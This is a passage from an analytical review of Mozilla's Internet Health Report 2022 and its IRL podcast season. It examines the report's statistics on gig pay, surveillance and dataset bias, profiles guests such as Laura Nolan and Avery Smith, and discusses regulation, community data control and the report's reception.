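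Mozilla also wrote that an estimated 40% of gig workers, who get deliveries, rides or other jobs from an app, earn less than their country's minimum hourly wage. The figure comes from *The gig workers index* (2021), a survey by Rest of World, a news organisation that covers technology outside the West.

Using each country's minimum wage is sensible, since the same dollar figure would mean different things in different places. But the result depends on how the survey treats expenses. A rider who takes in $3 an hour and spends $1 of it on fuel is above a minimum wage of $2.50 before expenses and below it after. Waiting time raises the same problem as on Mechanical Turk. The 40% also depends partly on which workers the survey reached, because no complete list of the world's gig workers exists from which to draw a random sample.

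Mozilla used the figure to support a claim that companies put productivity before fairness when they manage workers by algorithm. Low pay alone cannot show that the algorithm is responsible, because delivery riders may have earned less than the minimum wage before apps existed. A better test would compare app riders with riders whom restaurants in the same city hire directly, adjusting for hours and expenses. If the app riders earned more, they could still have a good case for higher pay, but it would be wrong to say that algorithmic management had made them poorer.

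### Cameras and propaganda

Mozilla wrote that there are up to a billion surveillance cameras in the world, or one for every eight people. This number, the largest it gives for surveillance, was a forecast from a 2019 Wall Street Journal article called *A World With a Billion Cameras Watching You Is Just Around the Corner*. The forecast may well have come true by 2022, but Mozilla should have said that it was a forecast.

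The number would be weak evidence of harm even if someone had counted every camera. A camera in a car park counts the same as a police camera with face recognition, and a world average doesn't show who lives under the most surveillance. To support its argument, Mozilla would need the number of cameras that authorities connect to recognition software and some record of whom they stop or arrest as a result.

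Mozilla also reported the number of countries where people used social media for "computational propaganda" in 2020, which Fernandez gives as 81. The figure comes from an inventory by Bradshaw, Bailey and Howard, who study organised manipulation of social media at the Oxford Internet Institute.

An inventory can miss campaigns that nobody has uncovered, so the true number could be higher. A country counts once whether it has a single small campaign or a large permanent operation, so the total indicates how widespread the practice is, but not how many people saw the propaganda or changed their minds because of it. If a later edition found more countries, that could mean more propaganda or just more people looking for it. The figure covers AI only in Mozilla's broad sense, since a government can pay people to post under false names without using machine learning.

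### Bias in scraped datasets

Popular benchmark datasets come largely from a few institutions. Mozilla wrote that many of them consist of material scraped from the internet, which "overwhelmingly" skews English, American, white and towards the male gaze, but it gave no percentages. Its source list includes Birhane, Prabhu and Kahembwe's *Multimodal datasets* (2021), a paper on misogyny, pornography and stereotypes in collections of images and text.

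The four parts of the claim need different evidence. Software can identify a text's language fairly reliably, but its country of origin is harder to establish because people all over the world write in English on American websites. To judge whether the people in photographs are white, someone has to sort them by appearance. Identifying the "male gaze", a term from criticism for showing women as objects for men to look at, requires interpretation. Researchers also have to choose a point of comparison, because a dataset could match the population of internet users and still underrepresent people who are not online.

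A skewed dataset does harm when developers use a system trained on it for people or places that the data barely covers. A collection of American road signs is suitable for a car that will only drive in America. But Larsen told Practical AI that image collections for diagnosing skin disease consist almost entirely of pictures of white skin, which leads to systems that fail on darker skin. Researchers can measure that kind of harm by testing a system separately on each group and comparing the error rates.

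## The podcast interviews, the remedies and the report's reception

Mozilla used the podcast to explore why a system fails some people and what anyone could do about it, since error rates show neither. The five episodes of *Season 6* (2022) have 21 guests, mostly engineers, researchers and campaigners.

| Episode | Subject | Some of the guests |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Military and surveillance work | An engineer who left Google, a professor who asks journals to retract papers |
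| 2 | Gig work | Delivery drivers in Ecuador, a researcher who audits pay |
| 3 | Maps and satellite data | A researcher who maps South African townships |
| 4 | Election disinformation | The founder of an African fact-checking network, a former Facebook engineer |
| 5 | Health care | The founder of a skin-health app, a developer of a Covid hotline in Rwanda |

Todd told Practical AI that the stories that resonated most had a "human element at the center", such as what it felt like to be an engineer at Google. Larsen wanted to cover different parts of the subject, including how to tell whether a system promoted as good for Africa or for women really is. She considered many of the guests heroes, even those with small projects.

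This is a reasonable way to choose podcast guests, but it means the season cannot show what is typical. The season has no engineer who thought hard about a military project and decided to stay on it, though such a guest might have been as informative as one who left.

### Laura Nolan and Project Maven

In 2017 Laura Nolan led a data infrastructure team in Google's Dublin office. As she recounts in Mozilla's *The Tech We Won’t Build* (2022), a senior colleague in San Francisco told her that her team would have to help build air-gapped data centres, which have no connection to outside networks. That would be complex and expensive, so she asked why Google wanted them. The answer was Project Maven, a Pentagon project to use AI to recognise people and objects in aerial surveillance footage, including video from drones.

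Nolan believed the system could track everyone in an area in close to real time. She heard about plans to let a user click on a house and see a timeline of its inhabitants' interactions. Google's leaders mostly presented the work as support for American troops. Others argued that the company should offer a neutral computing platform and let customers use it more or less as they wanted.

About 4,000 employees signed a petition asking Google to pledge never to build warfare technology. Nolan resigned, and Google backed out of the project under public pressure. She later spoke against autonomous weapons at the United Nations, and Stanford Law School's *Laura Nolan* lists her as a member of the International Committee for Robot Arms Control.

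Todd told Practical AI that Nolan's story offers a "blueprint" for engineers who want to know what their work is for, because Nolan looked around and talked to people in other departments. But in the episode, Nolan learns about Maven by asking one question, and she feels "very lucky" that her colleague answered honestly. If the colleague had been less candid, she might have helped build the data centres without knowing their purpose.

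Google is doing military AI work again. On 1 May 2026, the US Department of War, formerly the Department of Defense, named it among eight companies with agreements on using AI on classified networks, according to *Google DeepMind Resignations Put Pentagon AI Oversight Under Scrutiny* (EconoTimes, 2026). In June, *‘Google Management Has Lost Its Moral Compass'* (Collins, 2026) reported that a Google director had left over the company's Pentagon contracts. Sofia Liguori, a research engineer at Google DeepMind, the company's main AI laboratory, resigned in October. *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract* (Biddle, 2026) attributes her decision to current military contracts, not "speculative fears of an AI apocalypse".

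Another former employee, Alex Turner, had tried to stop the Pentagon deal from inside. In *Why I Left Google DeepMind*, he describes lobbying senior managers and proposing a framework that was never evaluated. He writes that Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, insisted the company's AI principles "haven't changed". Turner thinks powerful people and institutions failed to keep their ethical promises.

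In 2018 Google withdrew after a mass protest became public, but in 2026 employees resigned over contracts that Google had already signed. Two cases at one company are too few to establish when refusal works, though they suggest that resignations alone may not be enough. The Pentagon also has agreements with seven other companies that it could turn to if Google pulled out.

### Yves Moreau's requests to journals

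Yves Moreau, a professor of engineering at KU Leuven in Belgium, pressures academic publishers. He objects to research on the DNA or faces of persecuted minorities, including the Uyghurs in Xinjiang, China, because the authorities there use such technology to watch and detain people. By the time Mozilla released the episode, he had requested ethical investigations of around 60 articles in a dozen journals. One of the articles used AI to analyse the facial features of Uyghurs and Tibetans. By his own count, the campaign had led to eight retractions.

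Moreau argues that an ethical review should consider more than whether participants consented and whether the experiment could hurt them. He says several Chinese suppliers already sell video systems that can tag people by ethnicity. A volunteer who lets researchers measure her face cannot consent on behalf of everyone the police might later identify using the results.

Eight out of sixty is about 13%, but this is not quite a success rate, because some requests could still have been pending and journals may have rejected others after finding nothing wrong. A retraction can't make people forget a method they have already read about. Its main benefit may be to make future researchers and editors more careful, which is much harder to measure.

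### Avery Smith's images of dark skin

Avery Smith is a software engineer in Maryland whose wife, LaToya, died of melanoma, a serious form of skin cancer, in 2011. In Mozilla's *The AI Medicine Cabinet* (2022), he recalls that people generally believed at the time that Black people did not really get the disease. Melanoma is rare among Black people, but they are less likely to survive it. Olasoji (2022), in *Can We Build Less Biased Medical Bots?*, puts the lifetime risk of melanoma at 1 in 1,000 for Black Americans and 1 in 38 for white Americans. The five-year survival rate for skin cancer is 65% for Black Americans and 92% for white Americans.

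In 2017 Smith came across a research paper on diagnosing skin conditions with image recognition. It did not mention Black skin, so he phoned one of the researchers. He then found that a major image collection for this kind of research had tens of thousands of photographs but almost none of Black skin. He wrote a paper on the problem with a dermatologist, Adewole Adamson, and launched a web app called Melalogic in 2021. Users upload photographs of their skin and receive feedback from doctors. In exchange, Melalogic adds the anonymised and labelled photographs to a dataset for training diagnostic software.

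Melanoma is rare, so it is difficult to collect enough examples. At the rates Olasoji gives, about 10 in 10,000 Black Americans would get it in their lifetimes, compared with about 260 in 10,000 white Americans. The rate may be higher among Melalogic's users, since many probably come because something is wrong with their skin, but the app would still need a great many users to train and test software for melanoma. It could collect pictures of common conditions such as eczema much more quickly.

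Smith was still collecting pictures for the dataset in April 2022, although Mozilla's summary of the season presents it as something he had already created. Olasoji reported that Smith planned to launch a second version of the app, with instant feedback on photographs, within about a year. Sayles, a reporter for the *Baltimore Afro-American*, wrote that he was looking for volunteers and a co-founder to lead the computer-vision research. It is unclear whether he ever launched the automatic diagnosis.

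Other researchers are working on the same problem. *Revolutionizing melanoma detection through AI and diversified data* (Zheng, 2026) describes work by Roxana Daneshjou, a Stanford dermatologist, on AI that accounts for differences between patients. Better datasets may not be enough, since Daneshjou said in HCPLive's *What Dermatologists Can Do to Make AI More Equitable* (2026) that she could not yet endorse any particular camera system for photographing skin of colour.

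Mozilla had helped pay for Melalogic. Mozilla's *Avery Smith* lists him as a winner of one of its Creative Media Awards. Todd does not mention the award in the episode. Two of the other three guests also had ties to Mozilla, which Todd disclosed. One had led volunteers on its voice-data project, and the other ran its privacy guide for shoppers.

### How far the interviews can be trusted

Interviews are good evidence of how a harm happens. The survey of gig workers' pay could not show whether apps caused low earnings, but Mozilla's *When an Algorithm Is Your Boss* (2022) describes one way an app can reduce them. Eduardo Meneses, of the technology consultancy Thoughtworks, describes an app in Ecuador that suspends drivers for two days if a delivery takes more than 50 minutes, so one traffic jam can cost a driver two days' income. José Gonzalez, who delivers for a big international app in Quito,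 says drivers have no way to appeal its decisions.

Radhika Radhakrishnan studied diagnostic AI in hospitals around India. According to Mozilla's account of her research, people in villages had to sign consent forms to get treatment, though some could not read them. Doctors told her that everything was fine because nobody complained. A survey that counted signed forms would have recorded these patients as consenting.

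But these accounts do not show how many apps or hospitals work this way. The successful projects in the podcast are just as hard to generalise from. More than 2 million people have used Mbaza, a chatbot that answers questions about Covid-19 by phone and text message in Rwanda. It turns the caller's speech into text, picks out keywords, looks up the answer and reads it aloud. However, its developers worked with the national health agency and had a collection of Kinyarwanda recordings that had taken years to build, and developers elsewhere may have neither.

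The accounts are also one-sided, because no company that the guests criticise speaks in any of the five episodes. Nolan explains Google's case for Maven, and a researcher reports and disputes the delivery company Shipt's claim that its pay formula is fair. Listeners cannot tell whether the companies had a better defence.

Mozilla's *The Truth is Out There* (2022) comes closest to giving a company's side. Sahar Massachi, a former Facebook data engineer, describes working 14-hour shifts in a "windowless, stinky room" to protect elections in 2018. Justin Arenstein, who runs the fact-checking network Code for Africa, also gives Facebook some credit. He says his 30 fact-checkers produce about 2,000 checks a year, which lead Facebook to label or remove over 6 million posts.

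Arenstein's numbers give some support to Facebook's objection to the leaked figure on moderation hours, because an hour of outside fact-checking may affect far more posts than an hour of reviewing posts individually. Todd does not make this connection. She tells listeners that only a small proportion of moderation happens outside the United States, although the leaked figure covered only misinformation.

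### Regulation

On the facts page, Mozilla (2022) wrote that regulation can set "guardrails for innovation". Larsen told Fernandez that regulation is "good for business and consumers". Mozilla argued that regulation builds trust and helps companies compete on equal terms, since a delivery company that pays its workers fairly is at a disadvantage if its rivals can pay theirs less. Fernandez added that without enforcement, regulations are "nothing but words on paper". Mozilla supported the EU's Digital Services Act, which regulates online platforms, and American bills to make AI more transparent.

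The most serious criticism in the podcast comes from Aida Ponce Del Castillo, a lawyer at the European Trade Union Institute who wants stronger rules. She told Mozilla that the EU's AI Act, as the European Commission first proposed it, was "made just to put products into the market". She had hoped for new digital rights but found none. An algorithm could satisfy such a law and still treat workers unfairly.

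Ponce Del Castillo preferred a separate proposal on platform work, which would recognise platform workers as employees and let them ask why an algorithm made a decision and contest it. She also thought there was too much focus on transparency and too little on enforcement and fines. This is a useful warning for Mozilla, which strongly emphasises transparency, because a driver who learns why an app suspended her is no better off unless someone can make the company reverse the decision.

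Nobody in the podcast argues against regulation as such. The closest anyone comes is Yuly Ramirez, a delivery driver who helps lead an organisation of platform workers in Ecuador, who complains that the government puts its fear of falling behind technologically ahead of human rights. That fear may have some basis, because if strict rules made a platform leave the country, its drivers would lose that income, at least until another company replaced it. An economist or a government official could have discussed how likely that is.

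### Data that communities control

The facts page also recommends datasets that communities control. Mozilla's *AI from Above* (2022) features Raesetje Sefala, who uses AI to map South African townships, the areas to which the apartheid government forcibly moved Black people. Official statistics put the poor township of Tembisa and its wealthy neighbour in the same category. Sefala combined satellite images with a utility company's data on buildings, and local graduate students helped label the neighbourhoods. She then trained existing image-recognition models on these labels so that they could classify places outside the training data. She found that more than 2 million of the country's 12 million buildings were in townships.

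Activists can use the map to argue for better services, but a bank could use it to charge township residents higher interest. Sefala's employer, the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR), therefore makes people apply for access. Michael Running Wolf, who builds speech software for Indigenous languages, has a similar concern about archaeological sites, which are hard to protect once their locations become known. Astha Kapoor, who co-founded a research institute in India, proposes data stewards to represent a community's interests. She does not explain how a community whose members disagree about its data would choose a steward.

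This remedy is in tension with openness, one of Mozilla's own criteria for a healthy internet. Anyone can use the recordings in Common Voice, Mozilla's voice-data project, which covers more than a hundred languages. This open access helped Rwandan developers build Mbaza, but it also lets a large company use the same volunteers' voices to build a rival product. Open access seems right when the main problem is that a language has no software, and restrictions make more sense when publishing the data could expose people to discrimination.

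### Audits, independent research and refusal

Workers can also investigate an algorithm without the company's help. In 2020 Shipt replaced a pay formula that workers could understand with one they could not. Workers sent screenshots of their pay to a tool that Dan Calacci, a researcher at the MIT Media Lab, helped build. The tool inferred which formula Shipt had used for each worker and showed how their pay had changed. Using data from hundreds of workers, the team found that the new formula significantly cut pay for 41% of them.

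That is direct evidence of how a change in formula affected pay, but workers who suspected a cut may have been more likely to send screenshots. The figure also does not show whether Shipt paid less overall. If 41 out of 100 workers lost $2 an hour and the other 59 gained $1.39, total pay would stay almost the same. Those who lost money would still have good reason to complain, especially if nobody had told them about the change.

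Calacci says such tools are hard to build well because workers are used to polished apps from billion-dollar companies. He wants organisations outside research to take up more of the work.

Mozilla also calls for more AI research without big tech's money. One example is DAIR, which Timnit Gebru founded to do independent research after Google fired her as co-lead of its AI ethics team. Mozilla's own grants are another source of funding, though Google's search payments to Mozilla make them less independent than they look.

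Finally, engineers can refuse to build something. Moreau calls their ability to walk out and look for another job a "superpower". Delivery drivers who are barely getting by have much less of it. Engineers can also influence a company from inside. Massachi tried to make Facebook safer this way, though he says diplomacy with colleagues could take up almost 90% of the job. His example of a useful change is a "speed bump" that makes it harder to keep resharing a post.

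### Reception and the end of the series

Fernandez interviewed Larsen for the technology site TechRepublic four days after the launch. He mixed Mozilla's findings with market figures that are not in the text of the facts page, including a forecast that the AI sector would reach $300 billion by 2025. A reader could easily take these figures for Mozilla's. He also wrote that Mozilla's YouTube investigation worked with "tens of thousands of users", although few of the people who installed the extension reported a video.

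The host of Practical AI, the data scientist Daniel Whitenack, was sympathetic but asked how a team could possibly know all the ways people might use its technology. Todd answered with Nolan's story, which does not settle the matter because Google's leaders already knew what Maven was for. Larsen had given a better answer earlier in the conversation. She said that people harmed by a system know something about it that its developers may not, so they need a way to reach the developers. Such a channel would not prevent the first harm, but it could stop the same thing from happening to many more people.

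Other coverage mostly repeated Mozilla's message. Irish Tech News' *Power disparity in internet health* reuses passages from the press release, and Tech Newsday's *Mozilla Report Calls For Regulation As Solution to Artificial Intelligence Harm* uses the same Larsen quotation as the TechRepublic article. The Social Science Research Council, an American research organisation, listed the report among its field notes, but its entry, *The Internet Health Report 2022* (2022), consists of Mozilla's description of the first episode rather than an academic assessment.

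The 2022 edition appears to have been the last, since it is the latest in the table of editions on Mozilla's wiki. The podcast, *IRL*, continued without the report. A directory page for Mozilla's *AI from Above* lists announcements that *IRL* was nominated for an Anthem Award in December 2023 and became a Shorty Awards finalist in April 2024. The announcements are about the podcast as a whole and do not mention the 2022 season.
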